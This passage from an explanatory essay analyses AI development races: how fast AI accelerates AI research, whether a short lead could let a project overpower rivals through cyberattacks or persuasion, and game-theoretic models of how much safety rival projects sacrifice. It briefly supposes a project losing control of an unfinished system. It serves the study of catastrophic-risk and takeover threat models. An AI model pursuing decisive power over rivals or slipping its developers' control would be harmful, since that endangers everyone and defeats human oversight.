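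These leads are short compared with the three to eight years between the first nuclear tests of successive powers. But in the table, a leader four months ahead can make almost seven years of ordinary progress in that time if AI speeds up its research twentyfold, so the most important factor is how large *k* can become.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Workers' estimates of how much AI raises their productivity vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times in the company's document on Claude Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Research speeds up by less than workers' productivity does, because human labour is only one of its inputs. If *k* were 2 today, a four-month lead would amount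 to eight months of ordinary progress.

Cunningham and colleagues also calculate when the acceleration would become self-sustaining, without more staff or computing power. They estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch index. They also assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, because both have roughly tripled each year. So the acceleration sustains itself only if a gain of 0.065 points raises research effort by more than 1%, or about 15% for each full point.

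They compare this with actual progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Even if Anthropic's figure of a fourfold gain is accurate and the whole gain came in this period, it amounts to only 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

The comparison is rough because it treats engineers' reports about their own work as a measure of total research effort, and because it averages over a period in which each new point was probably more valuable than the last. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The latest models could therefore be closer to the threshold than the average suggests. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

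In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8%. Even if progress became three times faster, a four-month lead would equal only a year of progress at the ordinary pace.

### From research to force

Nobody has measured how many years ahead a project would have to be to disarm the others, and the answer probably differs between technologies. The United States did not use its four-year nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet programme.

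To overpower its rivals, a project would also have to turn its lead in AI research into a lead in the means of defeating them. Cunningham and colleagues expect any early acceleration to be narrow, with rapid gains in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics, and slower gains in messier work. A project might then be ten years ahead in finding flaws in computer systems but hardly ahead in building missile defences. Its lead in finding flaws could be enough to defeat a company, but a nuclear-armed state could still retaliate unless the project could disable or intercept almost all of the state's weapons.

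The leader would have to overpower its rivals before they caught up or sabotaged it. If the leader is four months ahead, a rival will match the leader's current AI in four months, however many years of ordinary progress separate them. A factory that takes two years to build won't help in that time unless AI also speeds up construction. Cyberattacks, persuasion and better use of existing weapons need less new equipment, so they are more likely ways to turn a short lead into a decisive one.

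Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless warn that small differences in technical skill between firms or states could lead to large differences in power. Their example is Anthropic or the American government having AI vastly superior to anyone else's. A rival could not easily detect this from public releases, because the leader's own researchers would use the new systems first.

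## How much safety do rivals give up to be first?

A project has a reason to give up some safety for speed if coming second could leave it at the winner's mercy. The race model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013 shows how much safety a project would give up in a simple case. Projects in the earlier example could choose only care or haste, but in this model they can choose any level of safety in between. Each project's choice depends on what it knows about its own strength and its rivals'.

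### The rules of the race

Each of the *n* projects has a capability, *c*, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and a project cannot change it. Each project chooses its safety level, *s*, the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).

A project's score is *c* − *s*. The project with the highest score finishes first, and only its AI affects the outcome. That AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A project receives 1 for its own safe AI, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* for a rival's safe AI, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a project does not care who wins, and at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The invented payoffs in the earlier example correspond to an enmity of 0.5.

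Total safety always lowers a project's score by one point, so μ determines how much that point matters. If μ is 5, capabilities are spread over five points, and a strong project can usually be careful and still win. If μ is 0.1, a weak project that skips its precautions will easily beat a strong one that takes them. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret μ as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

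Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium in three situations. They suggest that real projects might reach it gradually, as each trims its precautions a little in response to the others.

### Projects that know no one's capability

If no project knows even its own capability, all of them face the same problem and choose the same safety level, *s*. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

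Suppose one project lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its score rises by ε, so it now beats any rival that would have finished ahead of it by less than ε. The chance that its best rival was in this band is ε/μ. Winning gives the project an expected payoff of *s*, and losing gives it (1 − *e*)*s*, so winning is worth *es* more. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × *es*/μ.

The cut also has a cost. In the 1/*n* of cases where the project would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. The expected cost is ε/*n*. In equilibrium a small cut must gain exactly as much as it costs:

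*es*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

If the formula gives a number above 1, every project chooses total safety.

With two projects, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, each project chooses a safety level of 0.5. Cutting that level by 0.01 would raise a project's chance of winning by one percentage point. Since winning is worth 0.5 at this safety level, the project would gain 0.005, but it would lose the same amount through the added danger. If both projects had chosen 0.8, the same cut would gain 0.008 and lose only 0.005, so each would want to make it. If both had chosen 0.2, the cut would gain only 0.002, so each would do better to raise its safety level.

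So the projects cut safety only halfway, because winning is worth little if the AI will probably cause a disaster. But each still has an expected payoff of only 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both chose total safety.

### Projects that know only their own capability

A project that knows its own capability, *x*, can choose its safety level, *s*(*x*), accordingly. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable project ends up with a higher score, because otherwise it would do better to discard some of its capability. The most capable project therefore wins, so a project with capability *x* wins with probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all *n* − 1 rivals are less capable.

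A small cut in safety again lets a project overtake rivals slightly ahead of it. But more capable rivals also choose more safety, so their lead in score is smaller than their lead in capability. If safety rises by *s*′(*x*) for each extra unit of capability, the score rises by only 1 − *s*′(*x*). A cut of ε therefore lets the project overtake rivals with up to ε/(1 − *s*′(*x*)) more capability.

The expected gain is the chance that the strongest rival lies in that band, multiplied by *es*(*x*), the extra value of winning. The expected cost is ε multiplied by the chance that the project was going to win anyway. Setting the two equal and cancelling what they have in common gives

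*e*(*n* − 1)*s*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *s*′(*x*)).

A straight line solves this equation:

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

With two projects and an enmity of 1, each project chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A project with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1, and one with a capability of 1 chooses 0.5.

Under this rule, a project's best choice does not depend on μ. A higher μ, meaning a wider range of possible rivals, makes the project less likely to win, but it also makes a small cut in safety less useful in the same proportion. A higher μ therefore reduces the overall danger only by making a weak winner less likely.

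The rule also shows why projects are safer when they don't know their own capability. Even the strongest possible project, with capability μ, chooses a safety level of μ/(*en* − *e* + 1). Since enmity is at most 1, this is never more than μ/(*en*), the level every project would choose if it knew nothing. Learning its own capability therefore never makes a project more careful and can make it less so.

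### Projects that know everyone's capability

If all capabilities are public, only the leader and the runner-up matter. Let Δ (delta) be the gap between their capabilities and *s* the leader's safety level.

The runner-up can accept defeat, which gives it an expected payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*. To win, it must make up the gap by taking fewer precautions than the leader, so its own safety level must be below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is below that number too. It has no reason to try if *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as saying that *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

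*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1,

because this is the most safety it can afford without tempting the runner-up to overtake it.

Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and the gap is 0.3. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up could win only with a level below 0.3, which would give it a lower expected payoff than the 0.3 it gets by letting the leader win. If the leader chose 0.8, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.5, which would give it a higher expected payoff than the 0.4 it would get by staying behind.

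A small gap is very dangerous under this rule. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.05, the leader's AI has a 95% chance of causing a disaster. Two projects with equal capabilities take no precautions.

### The chance of disaster

Averaging the winner's chance of causing a disaster over all possible capabilities gives a formula for each situation.

| What projects know | Safety level of the winner | Probability of disaster |
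|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), or 0 if μ is at least *en* |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if μ is below *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if μ is below *e*; otherwise that amount plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |

The results for a few settings show how strongly the danger depends on them.

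| Projects | Enmity | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

The zeros depend on the assumption that a project can make its AI completely safe if it tries hard enough. If the best available precautions left a 10% risk, the lowest possible entry would be 10%.

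A higher μ reduces the danger in every situation, but Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to raise it, because it depends mostly on the technology. Their best suggestion is to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

Enmity is easier to change. In a race between two projects with a μ of 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 50% to zero with no information, from 67% to 56% with private information and from 67% to 42% with public information. To lower enmity, Armstrong and colleagues propose building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. Bova and colleagues use the same equations to show that a pledge to share the winner's profits would also lower the effective enmity.

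Adding projects makes the race more dangerous if they know either nobody's capability or everybody's. With public information, a fifth project gives the leader another rival that might be close behind. With private information, more projects can make the race safer. Only weak projects then take large risks, and a weak project can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely among five projects than among two. The risk in the table therefore falls from 3.0% to 1.3%. But at the same enmity of 0.5, five projects are safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8. When μ is 1, going from two projects to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

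Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour mergers. They say splitting projects up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams could somehow forget what they knew about one another.

### Why information adds danger

*AI race*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, cites the 2013 result as an example of an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Knowing its own capability never makes a project more careful, so giving each project this private information cannot reduce the risk of disaster. Then making every project's capability public can raise or lower that risk.

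When capabilities are private, the danger is that the winner is weak, which happens only if every project is weak. With n projects, the chance of this falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ, the importance of capability, rises. When capabilities are public, the danger is that the top two projects are closely matched, and the chance of this falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ. With two projects, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 10, the risk is about 1.3% if capabilities are private and 9.7% if they are public.

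Public information is safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low, because a leader can see when it is far enough ahead to be careful. With two projects and an enmity of 0.5, this holds until μ reaches about 1.67. At the maximum enmity of 1, the two are equally dangerous if μ is 1 or less, and public information is more dangerous above that.

Public information adds danger because, under the rules, the project with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. If two equal projects can see each other, either can turn a tie into certain victory by being very slightly less careful, and the other can then do the same. Projects that cannot see their rivals do not know what score they must beat, so a small cut in safety only slightly increases their chance of winning.

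If this is the explanation, anything else that makes a narrow lead matter less should also make the race safer. Luck would do this, and so would lower enmity, which in the model means that second place is worth more. Armstrong and colleagues qualify their results in the abstract of the 2016 journal version, adding that the findings can guide safer development if they persist in more realistic models.

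### Races that luck can decide

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. Each state still has a score equal to its capability minus its safety level, but the higher score no longer guarantees victory. If one state's score is higher by *d*, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*)).

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. If *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. With a score advantage of 0.1, a state wins about 65% of the time if *m* is 6 and 88% of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the higher score always wins, as in the 2013 model.

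When two equally capable states know each other's capabilities, a small cut of ε in safety now raises a state's chance of winning by only *m*ε/4. That raises its expected payoff by *es* × *m*ε/4, but the added risk lowers it by ε/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = 2/(*em*). With an enmity of 0.9, the states choose total safety if *m* is below about 2.2, a safety level of 0.44 if *m* is 5, and 0.11 if *m* is 20. In the 2013 model, they would take no precautions at any enmity above zero.

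Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that ignorance is still at least as safe as private information. They also find that greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous. But the comparison between private and public information changes. In their main example, with enmity 0.9 and μ = 1.44, private information is more dangerous until *m* reaches 6, after which public information is more dangerous.

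When information is public, the danger is sensitive to decisiveness because most of it comes from close races, where a small cut in safety can change who wins. When luck matters more, small cuts help much less, and both states quickly become more careful. When information is private, much of the danger comes from states that know they are weak. These states usually expect to be well behind, so a little luck changes their choices less.

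Even in the most decisive races, openness can add little risk. If *m* grows without limit, the 2013 formulas apply again, and with the same enmity and μ they give a risk of 49.5% whether information is private or public. Openness adds a lot of risk only when μ is higher and the race is decisive.

It is unclear which kind of race AI will be. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness is low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. AI companies that make better systems by adding computing power to known methods are closer to the second case, at least until they need a new idea. Frequent changes at the top of the Epoch index also suggest that the leading companies are closely matched, and decisiveness matters most in close races.

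In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that in 2022 the leading AI companies regularly published their results and still invested heavily in safety research, which the 2013 model would not predict. They think uncertainty about technical progress explains this. That is possible, but the companies might also have believed that no system they could build soon would be decisive or catastrophic. In that case, they were not yet in the race that either model describes.

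Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can lead states to cut precautions for an advantage that does not exist. The 2026 paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses the same kind of curve to model a contest between two countries. Its model includes technological uncertainty, which makes the stronger country less certain to win.

### Evidence from the Cold War

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their results with four historical races. They predict that a state that thinks it is far behind will take large risks if capabilities are private, but will give up if they are public. They predict the reverse for two states that are close, which take more risk when capabilities are public.

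Their example of a large gap with private information is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. He hoped the United States would conclude that it was behind and give way. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of missiles by 1959, but instead of giving way, the United States hurried to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

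This case supports the claim that fear of being behind can start a race, but that fear explains the later years poorly. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and it built most of them after learning it was ahead.

The space race is an example of a small gap with public information. President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American satellite programme only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. An American launch failed that December, and another succeeded in January. This sequence fits the prediction, but a failed satellite launch threatened nobody outside the programme, so it is weak evidence of how states behave when haste could cause a disaster for everyone.

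South Africa is an example of a small gap with private information. It built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and kept its progress secret. Other countries were suspicious, and the United States stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it, but no rival started a race in response.

In the last example, the gap between rivals is large and publicly known. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but chose peaceful nuclear technology under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that these countries knew they were too far behind for a race to be worthwhile. However, they could also expect harsh retaliation if they tried to build a bomb, and that might have been enough to deter them.

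The atomic bomb project offers some evidence about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb. The United States then spent heavily to speed up the work, and by 1944 the project was using 0.4% of the country's economic output. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which gave it another reason to hurry.

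### One winner and one level of enmity

Besides luck, the 2013 model leaves out the danger from projects that lose. A runner-up could cause a disaster while testing an unfinished system, or build its own dangerous AI soon after the winner finishes.

Emery-Xu and colleagues let the chance of avoiding disaster depend partly on the loser's precautions. Suppose that two states know nothing about capability, that enmity and μ are both 1, and that the more capable state always wins. If only the winner's safety matters, each state chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both states' safety counts equally, each chooses 0.25, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. They choose less because each state's precautions slow it as much as before but provide only half of the safety that protects its own victory. In later models, including *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the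 danger builds up throughout development.

Armstrong and colleagues also give every project the same enmity, but a real project can be much more hostile to one rival than to another. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States would not have accepted the risks of the Manhattan Project if it had feared losing to Britain rather than Germany. They add that enmity depends on the prize. A state would lose little by coming second in a race to build a better fighter jet, even to a bitter rival.

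When capabilities are public and rivals differ in enmity, the leader's safety level depends on the runner-up's enmity, not its own. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is the capability gap and *e* is the runner-up's enmity, because a higher level would tempt the runner-up to overtake it. If the gap is 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 against a runner-up with an enmity of 0.5, but only 0.3 against one with an enmity of 1. So if everyone knows who is ahead, reassuring the runner-up about what would happen to it after a defeat helps more than making the leader less hostile.

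Projects may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies care more about avoiding disasters than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy cutting corners.

### One choice that lasts for the whole race

In the 2013 model, each project chooses its safety level once. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that a company's investment in safety could change a lot over time. It might rise sharply if the company's leaders came to believe their current work could cause a catastrophe.

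There is good reason to doubt that projects are safer if they know nothing about their own progress. The model assumes that a project already knows exactly how dangerous each level of precaution would be, so learning about its progress tells it only how likely it is to win. In reality, a project that discovers how capable its systems have become also learns how much damage they could do. A company that did not know it was close to superintelligence would not know when to become more careful.

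The objection is weaker against the claim about rivals, because a project that finds out a competitor is close behind learns little about the dangers of its own system.

Other researchers have studied races with more than one decision. In *To regulate or not* (2019), projects must complete a number of rounds to win. Those that ignore safety procedures move faster and save money but risk disaster. A project that follows the procedures in half of the rounds runs half the risk.

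*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals see a company's new capabilities only after a delay, when the company deploys them. This assumption falls between private and public information and is closer to how AI companies work today. The paper also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms watch each other's progress and can stop for good, so each firm's behaviour depends partly on how quickly it learns what the other has done.

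A larger gap is not always safer in these more complicated races. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in a model by Stafford and others, a wider gap in performance reduces the risk if enmity is low but increases it if enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In its model, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. In the 2013 model, by contrast, the leader always becomes safer as its lead grows, up to total safety, because it can be certain that the runner-up will not win.

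### Does the model describe AI in particular?

Another reader objected that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that it would apply equally well to a superweapon or an easy way to engineer living things. Armstrong replied that the model describes a race in which a safe winner gains everything and an unsafe one ruins everyone, and that the other technologies lack these properties. The reader pointed out that a loser still receives 1 − *e*, which could represent life as a second-class citizen in a peaceful empire, and thought this looked much like the race for nuclear weapons.

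Armstrong answered that coming second in a nuclear race is not so bad. The reader wondered whether he would think so if Hitler had put more effort into a bomb and had not driven away Jewish scientists. Armstrong then accepted that the model could fit many problems, but suspected that it fitted AI more naturally than most. He argued that if neither side builds nuclear weapons, both end up in much the same position as after a very close race, except that they have saved money. With AI, the benefits of success would be enormous, and failure would be equally drastic.

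The equations are general, and Emery-Xu and colleagues apply theirs to biological weapons as well as AI. Their model could still be right about AI, but its relevance depends on whether AI really offers as large a prize and as large a shared danger as the model assumes, which the equations cannot establish.

Another reader thought that with as many as a thousand projects, several might succeed at almost the same time and divide the world among themselves. Armstrong replied that worlds with several powerful AI systems are among the hardest to reason about, and that it was unclear whether people would do better or worse in them. The 2013 model allows only one winner, so it does not cover this case.

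One critic of the 2013 report complained that it counted the time a project saves by neglecting safety but left out the damage to the project's reputation. Car makers fit airbags partly because customers want safe cars, and an AI company known for accidents and security failures might lose business. Another commenter replied that powerful organizations can protect their reputations by hiding their failures, as the Soviet government tried to do after the Chernobyl accident.

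Concern for reputation cannot deter companies from risking the disaster in the model, because no customers would be left afterwards. But smaller accidents on the way to superintelligence could drive away a company's customers and staff. If those losses slowed the project down, neglecting safety would speed it up by less than the score *c* − *s* implies.

### Secrecy and trust

If public information makes a race more dangerous, projects might have good reason to keep their capabilities secret. Armstrong and colleagues suggest secrecy for races in which capability or enmity is high, and more sharing when both are low. But they also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement. *AI race* calls this a second information hazard, since projects told that ignorance is safer might adopt a culture of secrecy.

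Under the 2013 formulas, with two projects, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, moving from public to private information reduces the risk from 42% to 33%. Staying open would reduce the risk by the same amount if openness lowered enmity from 1 to about 0.76, and would be the better policy if it lowered enmity further.

Nobody has measured how much openness reduces enmity between AI projects, and openness could also increase it, for example if a state learned that its rival was building AI for military use. But secrecy lets projects imagine that their rivals are further ahead than they are. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks of superintelligence, so the people whom a disaster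 would also harm would have less say in how much safety the projects give up.

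## When is it in a project's own interest to hold back?

A project that takes risks to win also endangers itself, so at some level of danger it might do better to slow down, even if it cares about nobody else. Four papers from 2026 use game theory to work out when this happens. Their answers differ, and in one paper no catastrophe is bad enough to make a project hold back.

### A race in which both projects add to the danger

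Another example with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. As in the first example, a hasty project always beats a careful one, and two projects that make the same choice have even odds of winning. But now each hasty project has a probability *p* of causing a disaster even if it loses the race, for instance by losing control of an unfinished system. If both projects are hasty, their risks are independent. The payoffs are again 1 for a project's own safe AI, 1 − *e* for a rival's and 0 for a disaster. The last three columns use an enmity, *e*, of 0.5.

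| This project | Its rival | Expected payoff | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 1 − *e*/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Hasty | Careful | 1 − *p* | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Careful | Hasty | (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Hasty | Hasty | (1 − *p*)²(1 − *e*/2) | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

If *p* is 0.2, each project does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *p* is 0.3, the game is a stag hunt. Care is better against a careful rival (0.75 rather than 0.70), but haste is slightly better against a hasty one (0.37 rather than 0.35). If *p* is 0.4, care is better in both cases, so a project should be careful even if it is sure its rival will hurry.

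Against a careful rival, haste raises a project's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. That gain is worth *e*/2, so care is better once *p* exceeds *e*/2. Against a hasty rival, care is better once *p* exceeds *e*/(2 − *e*). These two thresholds are 10% and 11% when the enmity *e* is 0.2, 25% and 33% when it is 0.5, and 45% and 82% when it is 0.9.

In the stag hunt, each project needs less trust in its rival as the danger rises. If *p* is 0.26, a project should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 80% likely to be careful too. If *p* is 0.3, a 26% chance is enough.

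A project's best choice against a hasty rival can be to take care, but only because both projects' haste adds to the danger. In the first example, only the winner's haste could cause a disaster, so a careful project could do nothing to reduce the risk from a hasty rival. Haste was therefore the better choice, however high that risk was.

### When the cost of catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race of this second kind, in which holding back makes nobody safer. Two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work that people can. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader pays a cost, *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe and gives the leader a value of *V*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*.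 If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose *π* is 0.8, *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and the AI is worth 20. The leader's expected payoff is −14 and the follower's is −20, so each player would rather lead, even though both payoffs are negative. A player would rather lead whenever the AI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying it has a positive expected payoff only if it is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 262.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which players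 deploy an AI that they expect to make them worse off.

The algebra is correct, but it compares leading only with following. It assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous AI. Tan lets safety improve with research time, but gives the leader and the follower the same *π*, so a player gains no safety by waiting.

If the rival would also wait, waiting yields 0 instead of −20, which is better than the −14 from deploying. So throughout the suicide region, a player should deploy if it expects its rival to deploy and wait if it expects its rival to wait, as in a stag hunt. Tan makes almost the same substitution when he turns to a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike first survives. The cost of war then stays in the comparison, and a higher cost makes a first strike less attractive.

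Tan defends his approach by arguing that the AI race has already started, so a player should treat its opponent's haste as given. He contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to race before the race begins. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of moving first.

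The cancellation also fails if the players' systems are not equally safe. Suppose a player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. With *D* at 100, being first is worth an extra 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. The more this player fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to win, and its rival may likewise believe that its own AI is the safer one. But a player that thought its rival's AI was safer would have a reason to let the rival go first.

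Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race. The disaster might persuade players that *D* is larger, but *D* does not affect their choice. Tan's prediction follows only if the disaster does not change what the players expect of each other. A disaster that frightened both players could convince each that the other was now willing to wait.

A cost that only the leader pays does not cancel out. Tan therefore proposes that developers post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy an AI without independent safety certification. In the example, a liability of 50 would raise the value at which a player deploys from 12.5 to 25. To make the leader count the full harm to both players, the liability would have to be 2*D*, twice the cost of global ruin. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much, but smaller sums would still help.

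### When a careful project can still win

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead two countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each country chooses to race or to pause. The winner's AI has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if that country raced, and is safe if it paused. Since a pausing country can still win, the "pause" is a slower, fully safe way of developing AI rather than a halt.

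A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, and a disaster is worth −*C*. σ (sigma) measures how much luck affects who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations somebody always builds it.

Suppose the countries are equally capable and σ is 0.1. A country that pauses while its rival races still wins 18% of the time. Since its AI would be safe, pausing reduces the chance of disaster from 15% to about 12%. The harm from a disaster, *C*, no longer cancels out, and if it is large enough, that three-point reduction outweighs the lower chance of winning.

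The formulas give two thresholds. Above the lower one, a country should pause if its rival does, and above the higher one, it should pause whatever its rival does. The table shows both thresholds for equal countries when *W* is 1.

| Luck (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | *C* of at least 2.2 | *C* of at least 53 |
| 0.1 | *C* of at least 1.6 | *C* of at least 8.9 |
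| 0.2 | *C* of at least 0.8 | *C* of at least 2.2 |

As luck matters less, a pausing country has less chance of beating a racing one, the higher threshold rises without limit, and the model approaches Tan's result. If pausing meant stopping work, the model would match Tan's result however much luck mattered, because the risk of disaster would be 15% whether or not the country joined its rival in the race.

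The 2013 model could already represent a disaster much worse than defeat by setting enmity low, because only the relative sizes of the three payoffs affect a country's choice, though Roussel and colleagues present this as an advance on that model. In their notation, enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*). With σ at 0.1, a mutual pause is stable if enmity is below about 0.39, and a country should pause whatever its rival does if enmity is below about 0.10. So a government would pause alone only if it thought that losing to its rival was at most about a tenth as bad as a disaster.

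An unequal race can have a different outcome. Suppose the stronger country would win 88% of the time if both paused, and that *C* is 2. The stronger country does best to pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker country does best to race, because racing while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

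Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly regard uncontrolled AI as very harmful. In 2023, over 30,000 people signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and later that year 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks at a summit in Britain. The letter and the summit show that worry has spread, but they don't measure how much worse than defeat any government considers a disaster, and the thresholds depend on that ratio.

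### When rivals can respond

In both models, each player chooses once. But a company that slows down can speed up again if its rival takes advantage. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two firms change speed whenever they like.

Safety research advances at a steady speed, *g*, which is slower than a firm's top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Once it goes higher, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster might strike and end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* when it advances at top speed and shrink at a rate *β* when its rival does. Two firms are "pacing" if they advance exactly as fast as safety research, and "racing" if they advance at top speed.

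If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), but both firms face the hazard. A mutual race is therefore better for them if the hazard is lower than that amount. If it is higher, they both prefer to pace.

One firm might also slow down alone. If the leader stays at the safe level while its rival keeps racing, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. It loses more this way than if the rival slowed down too. The leader therefore slows down alone only if the hazard is higher than (1 − *g*)*α*.

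In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The hazard can grow during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into the constant hazard under which racing would be worth the same. In the example this is 0.9, or a 59% chance of disaster in each unit of time. For each unit of initial profit, two firms at the safe level can expect 0.40 from pacing and 0.345 from racing. But if its rival never slows down, a leader that does gets slightly less than it would by racing. Each firm therefore wants restraint only if the other will respond.

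The leader begins the restraint by waiting at the safe level while its rival hurries to catch up. Both then advance only as fast as safety research does. But if capability is already far beyond the safe level, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up, so it keeps racing. Restraint is therefore easier to begin early. Faster safety research also helps, mainly because it reduces the extra growth a firm can get from racing.

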